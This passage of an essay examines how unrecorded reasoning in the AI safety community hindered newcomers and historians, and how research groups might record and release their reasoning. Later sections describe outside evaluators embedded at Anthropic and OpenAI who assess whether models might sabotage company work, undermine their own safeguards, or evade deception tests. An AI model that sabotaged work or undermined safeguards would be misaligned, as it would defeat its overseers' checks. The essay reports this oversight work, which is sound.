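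It gives less support on another line. Brockman wrote that Musk would be right to say the others "weren't honest with him in the end", because they had never given up on a for-profit. The lawyers' quotation stops there, but Brockman's sentence continues "just without him". The missing words suggest that Musk had known about the for-profit plan and that the others hoped to carry it out after getting rid of him. The previous sentences are about a possible future fight, so Brockman was probably predicting what Musk could say if they went ahead. OpenAI doesn't discuss the line directly, and its own extract also leaves out part of the entry.

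Even a complete set of emails would leave out a lot. In December 2018 Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware, but added that he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". Fundraising and hardware had driven most of OpenAI's big decisions since the previous summer, so the written record is probably least complete on the subjects that matter most to a historian.

Some of the emails only report what someone else said. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between Musk and the other founders, told Musk that Altman had said Holden Karnofsky was "irked" by the move to a for-profit. By her account, Karnofsky, whose Open Philanthropy was already a major funder, had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. This reached Musk third-hand, and Karnofsky may have put it quite differently.

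Musk's story about why he helped start OpenAI depends on a conversation too. He has said that he used to talk about AI safety late into the night with Google co-founder Larry Page, and that Page didn't take it seriously enough. During the trial he repeated that Page had called him a "specieist" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Altman's first email to Musk about the project mentions Google but not this argument. The story fits Musk's fear of Google, but his emails from 2015 and 2016 are better evidence of that fear than his testimony a decade later.

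### Amodei's memo on scaling

Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, has described another internal document from about the same time. He called it "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and said in early 2026 that he had held the same view since 2017. Its main claim was that clever new methods matter very little. He explained it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, and thought he had listed seven things that do matter:

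- the amount of computing power
- the amount of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- how long the training lasts
- a goal for the training that keeps working at any scale
- two technical points about keeping the calculations numerically stable

The memo covered AI in general, including robots and game-playing programs. If he wrote all this in 2017, he anticipated much of how AI later developed.

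Nobody appears to have published the text, so readers have to rely on his memory, and his dates don't quite fit together. He said that he wrote it when GPT-1, the first large language model in OpenAI's GPT series, "had just come out". OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. But he also said that "The Bitter Lesson", a well-known essay with a similar message by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, came out a couple of years after the memo. The essay appeared in March 2019, which fits a 2017 memo better. Perhaps he was thinking of the period when his colleagues were still working on GPT-1. The memo would have been a somewhat bolder prediction if he wrote it before GPT-1 came out.

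Sutskever's emails from the summer of 2017 make Amodei's account more believable, since they show that a senior colleague already thought progress depended mostly on hardware. But Sutskever also listed several key ideas that were still missing, such as how to build a curious system, and expected better hardware to help people find them. Amodei remembers making a stronger claim, but he described the memo after bigger models had kept improving for years, when it was easy to remember the points that had turned out to be right. The original memo would show whether he had also made predictions that failed.

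## What unwritten reasoning cost newcomers and later researchers

No lawsuit made public the unpublished reasoning of the rest of the AI risk community, so people who arrived later could learn much of it only by asking someone who knew it. In 2023 Euan McLean, who had trained as a physicist and worked in communications at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, started asking in a fairly organised way. McLean (2024) explained in *Big Picture AI Safety* that reading might not be enough, because many of the field's ideas existed "only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations" at AI companies and shared offices.

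McLean interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent one, and what mistakes the community had made. He had a standard list of questions, but he changed the wording as he went along and didn't always stick to the list. He asked people to give their own views and set aside what others thought.

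He found more disagreement than he had expected, and more than he thought an outsider would guess. Seven people accepted some version of the usual story, in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be much like the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. When he asked about mistakes, nine said the case for AI risk relied too heavily on abstract theory, especially in Yudkowsky's Sequences and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Eight thought the community was too insular, and four thought many of its members didn't think enough for themselves.

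People meant different things by "insular". Two regretted that the community had dismissed researchers who study present harms such as racism, and two wanted more contact with universities. Two thought computer scientists ignored other disciplines, and two disliked the jargon. Holly Elmore, who favours a pause in AI development, suspected that the insularity was deliberate. She recalled people complaining that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were joining and that the field had become less fun.

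McLean's numbers are minimums, since not every subject came up in every interview. He chose people partly for variety and seniority and partly for availability, and all of them were at least somewhat convinced that AI is an existential risk. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available. He also interviewed only people who had entered the field, which is a bigger problem for judging what newcomers lost. His sample would not have included someone who read *Superintelligence* in 2016, had questions, found nobody to ask and went into another field.

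### Learning by being in the building

In about 2015, Carrick Flynn flew from the United States to Oxford at four days' notice to spend three weeks as a temporary office manager at FHI, because he wanted a chance to become fluent in the field. Two years later, he was managing FHI's AI strategy programme and had been its main recruiter for over a year.

In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn (2017) wrote that a large majority of people interested in the subject, even extremely talented ones, would find it difficult to contribute directly in the near term. The field first needed what he called "disentanglement research", which turns huge, muddled questions into ones that ordinary researchers can work on. He thought Bostrom was excellent at this but had no idea what made people good at it. His best advice to anyone who wanted to try was to read around, find a topic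 and "do magic".

Readers wanted something more specific. One searched the MIRI and FHI websites for "disentanglement", a term Flynn had made up for his post, and got no results. This reader asked for three examples of good work, with a sentence or so on each, and a list of open questions. Another was interested in Flynn's tentative suggestion that governments should fund joint research projects in neutral countries, but had found little written about it.

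Flynn mentioned in an endnote that people could "pick up a huge amount through osmosis at FHI". This was probably true, so the best introduction to AI strategy was to work there, in Oxford. The most urgent vacancy he advertised was a temporary junior position for EU citizens.

He also wrote that he had heard at least minimally plausible arguments that openness and antitrust law might be bad in this area, and that invasive surveillance might be good. He stressed that these ideas were tentative and that nobody held them strongly. But he didn't give the arguments, so a newcomer who read that ordinary political instincts might be wrong about AI couldn't check whether they were.

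Unwritten reasoning was one obstacle, but Flynn also blamed a shortage of managers and institutions. One commenter doubted that disentanglement was the right skill to look for. The commenter wrote that someone with years of experience in the medical establishment could take minutes to refute ten clever outsiders' theories about it, and that AI strategy might likewise need people who had worked in governments and companies. If that's right, Flynn was telling some of the most useful people to wait. His post now carries a note that he no longer endorses it.

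### Drafts that strangers couldn't see

Living in the right city helped less if the discussion took place in a document that only invited people could open. In January 2019 Wei Dai asked LessWrong readers, *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?* He had noticed private drafts about AI safety often got about ten times as many comments as a typical public post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research. Some comments came from people who almost never wrote in public. Many ideas from the comments never reached the published version because the author disagreed with them or didn't have room.

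A commenter who preferred private drafts gave good reasons for them. Authors can choose the critics most likely to help, and they can make embarrassing mistakes without leaving a permanent record. The critics know the author will take them seriously. The commenter admitted that some people who would do well in a network for sharing drafts might never get into one, but thought its members could watch for good public comments by outsiders. Someone replied that people generally don't do this.

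In another comment, someone who was apparently Dai described getting access to a couple of important drafts only after hearing about them by accident and asking for an invitation. A student in Brazil, less well known in the community than Dai, probably wasn't finding such drafts at all.

People in the community had known the case against private discussion for years. *Why I prefer public conversations* (2012) called public conversations a public good and quoted Yudkowsky, who usually declined to correspond with one person because it took as much effort as talking to thousands. But strangers who read a public conversation later get most of the benefit, while the author risks looking foolish.

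Private drafts could also leave insiders unaware of each other's thinking. Later in 2019, Dai saw a small sample of unpublished documents on AI governance and reported that their authors all seemed to assume that a reasonable amount of safety research would make AGI safe. They worried mainly that competitors would spend too little on it. But technical researchers were by then discussing whether any feasible amount would be enough. If not, governments might have to slow or stop AI development. One reader confirmed that most governance researchers who weren't closely involved in technical work did think a reasonable amount would be enough.

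Somebody suggested that technical researchers tell them. Dai thought this would be hard, because researchers had reasons to keep quiet about their doubts. He knew at least one person who had left a safety organisation partly because the problem had come to seem too difficult. Another had told him privately that they had little idea how their own research would eventually help make AI safe, and as far as he knew hadn't said so in public. A commenter had a very different impression of the field but preferred to drop the subject, because he and Dai couldn't settle it without discussing particular people. Dai's evidence is second-hand and covers two unnamed researchers, but the exchange illustrates the problem, because he and the commenter disagreed about what researchers believed and neither could show the other any evidence.

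### Which arguments still counted

A newcomer who read everything in print could still end up studying the wrong things. In September 2017 Flynn told readers that the best resource, once they were interested, was still *Superintelligence*. If the commenter remembered the talk of that summer correctly, some insiders had already moved on from the book's model of the risk, but nobody had yet written a comparable book about the newer one.

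Sometimes researchers did record a change of mind publicly, but where hardly anyone would look, such as in an old post that its original readers had no reason to reopen. In 2017 Dai reread a March 2016 post about Paul Christiano's approach to AI safety and noticed two short notes that Christiano had added later. In one, Christiano wrote that by the end of 2016 the problem in the post no longer seemed the most serious. Dai took this to mean that Christiano had found other parts of his approach harder than expected, and passed it on to a researcher who was comparing that approach with MIRI's.

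Dai also pointed out that several people, some of them at MIRI, had looked into Christiano's approach without writing down their criticisms. He worried that each had thought of different objections and decided they weren't too bad, without knowing what the others had found. If five people each find a different flaw, and each flaw alone would leave the approach with an 80% chance of working, all five will be fairly optimistic. But if the flaws are independent, someone who knew about all of them would put the chance at about 33%.

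### Taking other people's word for it

People who can't see the reasons for a view often adopt it anyway because they respect the person who holds it. One of McLean's interviewees, Ole Jorgensen, thought there were probably "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". Jamie Bernardi found this more worrying now that the community influenced government policy, because so much depended on a few people's judgement.

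Deference also makes published estimates hard to interpret. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours put the risk of machine intelligence causing a serious catastrophe within a century at between 1% and 10%, based on interviews with Bostrom, Soares, Jaan Tallinn, an anonymous professor and a few others. Dai was surprised that the estimate was so low, and suggested that the interviewees might not have wanted to sound alarmist, or might have given Wiblin figures already adjusted towards other people's. In the second case, the figures weren't independent. Readers couldn't tell from the published figure, so Dai wrote to Wiblin to ask.

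### What later researchers can't cite

Later researchers also had trouble using what they had heard. Flynn's post quotes an unpublished draft by his colleague Allan Dafoe that divides AI strategy into four areas. Until Dafoe's research agenda came out in 2018, anyone building on the draft could cite only that quotation. Dai doesn't name the researchers he mentions, so a historian can cite only his mention of them. Dead links and disputes over who first had an idea, such as the paperclip maximizer, cause similar trouble with older work.

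Some conversations intended for publication never appeared. In 2022 the AI company Conjecture invited people from leading AI companies and safety organisations to discussions it planned to publish. According to *Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI discussions*, an OpenAI researcher took part, but OpenAI then strongly recommended that the researcher not publish the discussion, so Conjecture didn't publish it.

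Duplicated work is harder to show. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, keep reinventing their methods. But those methods were in print, so the duplication came from not reading outside the community. The clearest case of duplication caused by an unwritten idea is probably still the guessing about timeless decision theory in 2009.

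Hardly anyone has measured how much unwritten reasoning held back newcomers and later researchers. McLean counted opinions, Dai's figure for comments on drafts was a rough impression, and the other evidence is mostly what participants remember. Nobody seems to have counted the people who gave up, or the hours newcomers spent reconstructing arguments that someone could have explained in ten minutes. A survey of people who applied to FHI in 2017 and went elsewhere would be a start.

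### Studies by outsiders, and the dispute over peer review

Academics have also begun to study the community, though they have mostly asked how it works rather than whom it missed. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) looked at its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argued that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Their paper opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and ends up building language models at a tech company.

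The student's story suggests that newcomers weren't entirely shut out, since the community worked hard to attract people and most of what she reads is public. But she learns which problems matter from people who already agree with each other. A newcomer like her may also have trouble working out what the field includes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers the obvious definition, that AI safety is research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. It presents evidence that members of the community would probably accept this definition but often speak and act as if they didn't. Someone working on biased hiring software could fit the definition and still find that insiders don't consider the work AI safety.

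The philosopher David Thorstad, who examined the power-seeking theorems, has also criticized effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. He argued in 2023 that many of the movement's most important texts are blog posts, forum posts and podcasts that no independent expert has reviewed. Readers can comment only after publication, and few have spent years on the subject. When Open Philanthropy paid experts to review a report, it told the report's author who the reviewers were, and it had more or less decided to publish whatever they said. The reviewers therefore had good reason to be polite and no power to insist on changes. Thorstad thought most scholars ignored such work because it was poorly reviewed, which means they don't correct its mistakes either.

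He supported his case for peer review with a study of leading economics journals, in which the papers that referees liked best later received the most citations. This is decent evidence that referees can predict what other economists will find useful. It is weaker evidence about AI strategy, which has no similarly settled group of experts to choose referees from.

The usual reply is that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time in AI. Overworked reviewers in computer science have also started handing reviews to ChatGPT. Academic publishing has blind spots too. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) reports that the editors of the *First Monday* special issue that included Ahmed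 and colleagues' paper argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science.

Informal comments can catch mistakes too. *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* (2026) made a proposal close to Thorstad's and referred readers to him for a more rigorous argument. Its author had recommended a review service, mistakenly believing that a well-known academic publisher ran it. A reader pointed out the error in the comments, and the author corrected the post.

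Speed is a good reason to post a paper before review, but it doesn't explain why nobody reviews it afterwards. David Krueger, an AI professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said that they were busy, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The last answer is the most discouraging for a newcomer. Peer review can't help with an argument that nobody has written down, but an author who has to satisfy a stranger will usually state the premises and where they came from, so other strangers can read them too.

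### What became easier

Newcomers have had a much easier time since about 2018. The Alignment Forum, which anyone can read, opened in October 2018, replacing an older site for a narrower kind of research, and its founders wanted it to bring in new researchers as well as serve established ones, according to *AI Alignment Forum*. The researcher Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter the same year. It summarised new work for people who couldn't keep up, and had reached its fiftieth issue by March 2019. AISafety.info, which grew out of a project by the YouTuber Robert Miles, publicly answers common questions, including many that a newcomer might once have had to ask in person.

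Courses probably helped most, because they tell people what to read and in what order. BlueDot Impact runs an introductory one, and *Field Building Analysis*, a machine-written summary of other sources, reports that 37% of its 2022 students now work full-time in AI safety. Many of them may have been heading into the field already, and there is no comparison group. The same summary estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, far too many to learn the important arguments in person at one institute.

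Personal contact with an expert is still scarce. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, received about twenty times as many applications in 2025 as in 2022, and Transformer reports that it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. People who don't get in can at least study the material on their own, which was much harder in 2010.

### What is still hard

Many of the field's researchers and funders still live and work close together in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been hiring, told Transformer how much easier it was to choose someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". Because hiring acquaintances is easier, good public documents don't fully solve the problem. People who work on alignment professionally also have to earn the trust of existing members before they can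 join the Alignment Forum, usually through their posts on LessWrong.

Funding also comes from a small group. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. The criticism is somewhat more credible because Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

The largest remaining gap is probably inside the AI companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed research papers before publication, mostly for anything that might make the company look bad. Researchers who expected trouble getting permission sometimes didn't start the project. This is worse for outsiders than a private draft, because there may never be a draft to ask for. *Has private AGI research made independent safety research* proposes letting some independent researchers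 see the companies' private knowledge without joining them, but doubts that many would accept, since academics need to publish.

A planned journal could help with the older problem of citation. According to *An alignment journal coming soon*, its organisers want to offer faster reviews, pay for some of the work, and keep a permanent record of papers that others can find and cite. The journal could review an argument that now exists only in forum posts if somebody writes it up and their employer lets them submit it.

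## What a research organisation should record and release

People often leave an argument unwritten because they don't want to publish it, but a group can record its reasoning without releasing it. A dated note in a locked folder stays private, and the group can still show it to a new colleague or release it ten years later. If Amodei's memo on scaling survives, for example, he or OpenAI could settle the confusion about its date by releasing it. Nobody can do the same for the 2009 Asilomar panel's reasons for feeling reassured, unless a panellist kept notes. Even MIRI's 2018 policy restricted only what staff released, so it allowed them to keep thorough records.

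### Private notes with public dates

Outsiders can't tell whether the author of a private note changed it after the event. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, solves this problem with little effort. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. The group posts the string on the day it finishes the note. When it releases the note years later, anyone can run the same program and confirm that the text is the same. A very short note needs some random characters added before it is hashed, because otherwise someone could guess the text and check the guess against the posted string.

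A published hash proves only that a file existed by a certain date. Someone could post hashes of ten contradictory forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true. If the organisation also keeps a public, numbered list of its notes, readers can at least see that the other nine exist and ask what they contain.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 guidance on "reasoning transparency" is a good model for what a note should contain. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote it after moving there from MIRI, advised writers to start with a summary of their conclusions, point out which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. Stating the kind of support is particularly useful in private notes, because a reader can't distinguish "I read the study carefully", "a colleague told me" and "this is my intuition" once someone has turned them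 into a probability. It takes a few minutes, and it would have met one of Goertzel's requests, which was that the Singularity Institute admit it if the Scary Idea was mostly an intuition.

The year before, Open Philanthropy had decided to publish less about its own decisions, largely because explaining them took so much staff time. The two policies are reasonably compatible, since a clear memo is worth writing even if only six colleagues read it.

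### Conversation notes and interviews

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford computer science graduate student, met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to argue about MIRI's strategy. The edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, opens with Karnofsky explaining that he had called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to each other that MIRI's strategy was bad, but he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why.

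MIRI (2014) recorded the conversation, transcribed much of it, and edited and paraphrased the transcript for clarity, length and privacy. The result was 62 pages long and came with a summary of twelve disagreements, each with a page number and a phrase to search for. Steinhardt wrote the first draft of the summary. Yudkowsky felt it expressed several of his views poorly, so he wrote his own versions, and Steinhardt put these next to the originals without trying to find a compromise. MIRI published the summary once all five people were happy with it, eleven weeks after the meeting.

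Amodei, Steinhardt and Yudkowsky stated their views side by side and approved the wording, so readers can look up what Amodei thought eight years before he co-founded Anthropic. He and Steinhardt found the kind of failure in Yudkowsky's smiley-face example implausible. They also thought an AI that only answers questions was relatively plausible, while Yudkowsky thought it would be really hard to build. By contrast, people who argued about GPT-4 in 2023 had to infer such views from old essays about other subjects.

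Because everyone had to approve the text, participants dropped a couple of points they couldn't agree on how to phrase, and these may have been among the most interesting. Printing both versions, as Steinhardt did elsewhere, would have been better. A paraphrase also can't settle a later argument about someone's exact words, so the organisation should keep the recording or the unedited transcript privately. MIRI avoided this problem when it published its online discussions from 2021 by editing them as little as possible, but this left outsiders with a great deal to read. For routine meetings, a better model is the conversation that MIRI (2014) had with Steinhardt the following January, where the same method produced six pages in three weeks.

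Interviews put researchers' reasoning on record while leaving most of the work to the interviewer. In 2019 AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, interviewed five researchers, most of them fairly optimistic about AI safety, including Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Robin Hanson. Shah thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future, mainly because researchers would notice problems in time and fix them. Hanson used the economics of hired agents to argue, as he did against Christiano, that losses tend to be limited even when the agent is cleverer than the person who hired it. Shah found this hard to believe and asked for specific papers, since he and others had searched and found few. The interview left the disagreement unresolved but recorded a claim that others could check against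 published research.

Interviewers also influence how readers understand the answers. AI Impacts described the researchers as optimists, and a reader pointed out that some of them still put the risk of catastrophe at around 10%, which most people would consider alarming. About five months after his interview, Shah wrote that he still broadly agreed with it but would now emphasise different points. Interviewees should be able to add dated notes like this to the published version. A larger set of interviews, such as McLean's 17, gives some idea of how common each view is.

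### Paying for explanations and asking for reviews

A transcript or rough note can still be hard for a newcomer to understand. Distillation means rewriting an idea so that new readers can understand it quickly, and an organisation can pay someone other than the original researcher to do it. In the earlier example, a rough note takes ten hours to understand and a careful paper takes three, so each reader of the paper saves seven hours. If a writer spends ten hours understanding the note and sixty writing the paper, the time saved equals the writer's seventy hours once ten people have read it.

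Volunteers find it hard to keep rewriting rough notes as clear explanations. Distill, an online journal that Olah and Carter helped found in 2017, published unusually clear explanations of machine learning until 2021, when it paused because its volunteer editors had burnt out. AISafety.info has paid people to write some of its answers. The main danger is that the writer fills gaps in the argument with their own ideas, so the original author should check the new version, and the rough note should stay available next to it.

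David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, argues that AI safety researchers should submit more work for peer review. He considers publication, like public conversation, a public good, so authors who ask only whether a paper is worth their own time will publish too little. He also says writing for reviewers makes him think more clearly, and he suspects reviewers would quickly reject some forum posts as incomplete or as repeating work the authors didn't know about.

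A researcher who works on neuroscience and AI safety disagreed, arguing that getting results into machine learning conferences would cut some people's research output by half or more. This researcher wrote blog posts for neuroscientists and emailed them questions about their papers. Some replied that, apart from the referees, nobody outside their own circle seemed to have read the paper so closely. Manheim answered that few people are this proactive. As a compromise, he suggested posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal for the comments, and deciding afterwards whether to finish the process. This seems right for the few arguments that decide where an organisation spends its money, but reviewing every memo would waste time.

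### Delayed release

The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee releases its decision the day it is made, minutes three weeks later and full transcripts after about five years. A research organisation could similarly publish its conclusion at once, a summary within weeks and the complete record much later. But the study of this committee that Bostrom cited found less open dissent after members learned that transcripts would be released, even though they knew about the delay. A summary without names probably reduces candour less than a transcript does, however long the transcript stays closed.

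Old records also show why people should agree on the terms of release early. Nobody had asked members of the Extropians list for permission to publish their posts later, and by 1996 getting it would have meant finding every member. By contrast, an archive kept Lenat's files behind a password during his lifetime, and they became available soon after he died. An organisation can ask for consent at the meeting, write the release date on the file, and deposit a copy with a library. It shouldn't keep the only copy itself, because it may close, as FHI did in 2024.

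### Safety cases and assessors inside AI companies

The public can't wait five years to find out whether an AI system already in use is safe. Some companies therefore write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's Risk Reports have a similar purpose. These documents state premises that critics can dispute, whereas Goertzel and Karnofsky had to supply the premises of the arguments they criticised. But companies leave some evidence out of the public versions, so outsiders can't check every step.

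METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has read some of this missing evidence. In 2025 it reviewed a pilot risk report, working from redacted and unredacted drafts and asking Anthropic for more information. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. When METR (2026) reviewed a later report, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, it also assessed what Anthropic chose to redact. METR (2026) also reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and published its original review together with an updated one that covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

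#### The terms of access

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information might help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so the company lets evaluators see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto these conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

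OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Two of the assessors have described their terms in some detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these with the terms of METR's report on Anthropic from the same month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

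| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models try to undermine their own safeguards | How well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
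| What the assessor can still disclose | Whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information | The conditions and limits of its work | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one full copy will exist outside Transluce. That copy would be much more useful to historians if it had a set date for public release.

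#### What outsiders learn

METR's report on Anthropic shows what this kind of access can produce. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

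Readers were told this conclusion and how uncertain it was, but not most of the reasons for it. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, and published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The redactions are more serious because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

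METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report still revealed something the public couldn't have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what METR disclosed about that version with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a factor above two plausible. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that needed permission to publish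 might not have been able to report that.

Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the report, none of the additional information that companies redacted was important to its conclusions, except where noted. How fast one company improves its models is probably a more sensitive subject.

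OpenAI's programme has more obvious limits. In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but Transluce wrote that the access it has isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

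Apollo's rule about conversations matters most for unwritten knowledge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish information based on what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule sensibly prevents gossip from being reported as findings, but when the only evidence is what people said, OpenAI can keep something out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

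### A worked example

Suppose ten researchers run a small AI strategy group. They meet for two hours to discuss how likely it is that AI will be able to do nearly all remote office work within five years. Before the meeting, their median estimate is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. They review some published trends that most of them hadn't studied and decide these double the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. One member then passes on an unpublished result from a friend at an AI company. The group decides this raises the odds by another factor of 1.5, to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Two members disagree and stay at 20%.

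Each person should write down an estimate before the meeting, again after discussing the published trends, and again after hearing the private result. The order matters because people who have heard a secret can't easily work out what they would have thought without it. The notes should also include the exact wording of the question, the reasons on both sides, the source of the private result, what evidence would lower the estimate, and what the group will now do differently. In this case, the group is moving two people from long-term theory to work that could be useful within three years.

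| Part of the record | When to release it | Reason for any delay |
|---|---|---|
| The question, and the estimates without names | Within a week | None |
| The published evidence and how much it changed the estimate | Within a week | None |
| That one private source accounts for the rise from 33% to 43% | Within a week, if this won't identify the source | The company might work out who talked |
| The two dissenters' reasons | Within a month | They should approve the wording |
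| The change of plan | As soon as staff and funders know | They should hear it from the group first |
| The private result | When the company publishes it or agrees to its release, with a check every six months | It is confidential and might help competitors |
| The full notes, with names | Deposit now and open after ten years | People may want to speak freely |

A stranger can check the reasons for the 33% and decide whether to trust the group about the rest. Without the published note, someone who met several members separately and heard the same high number from most of them could easily think those members had reached it independently. If the private result is a method others could copy, the notes should record only that the group heard about it and how much it changed members' estimates. Someone who wasn't at the meeting should make the six-monthly check, because people who have kept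 a secret for a while may stop asking whether they still need to.

Each of the ten members might spend fifteen minutes in total on three short forms, and one person might spend three hours writing the notes. That adds five and a half hours of work to the twenty hours the group spent in the meeting.

### The case against keeping records

Five and a half hours of record-keeping is too much for every meeting. Open Philanthropy, which had much more money than a group of ten, still decided it was spending too much time explaining itself. A reasonable rule is to keep a full record only when a discussion changes an important estimate, a budget or a plan. If that happens once a month, the records take about 66 hours a year, or less than two weeks of one person's time.

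The legal risks are harder to limit. Greg Brockman's private journal ended up in court, and a research group's notes could too. In the example, the friend at the AI company may have broken a confidentiality agreement, and writing down the friend's name would create evidence of it. The group can leave out the name or refuse to hear the result. Before any dispute begins, it should also get legal advice on how long to keep its notes, since deleting them once a lawsuit looks likely can be illegal. But records can also help the people who kept them. When Musk's lawyers quoted selectively from the notes of a 2017 call, OpenAI could answer them because it had the rest of the notes.

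People may also write less candidly if they expect someone to read the record, or save the important part for a phone call, as Altman did when he didn't want to discuss fundraising by email. A record like that can be worse than none if later readers assume it is complete. A group can reduce the problem by leaving the discussion unrecorded and writing down only the estimates, reasons and objections at the end, with a line saying so. This probably won't be enough for someone who doubts that their own organisation's research is useful, like the researcher who admitted as much to Wei Dai only in private. Anonymous forms might help a little, though in a group of ten, colleagues can often guess who wrote what.
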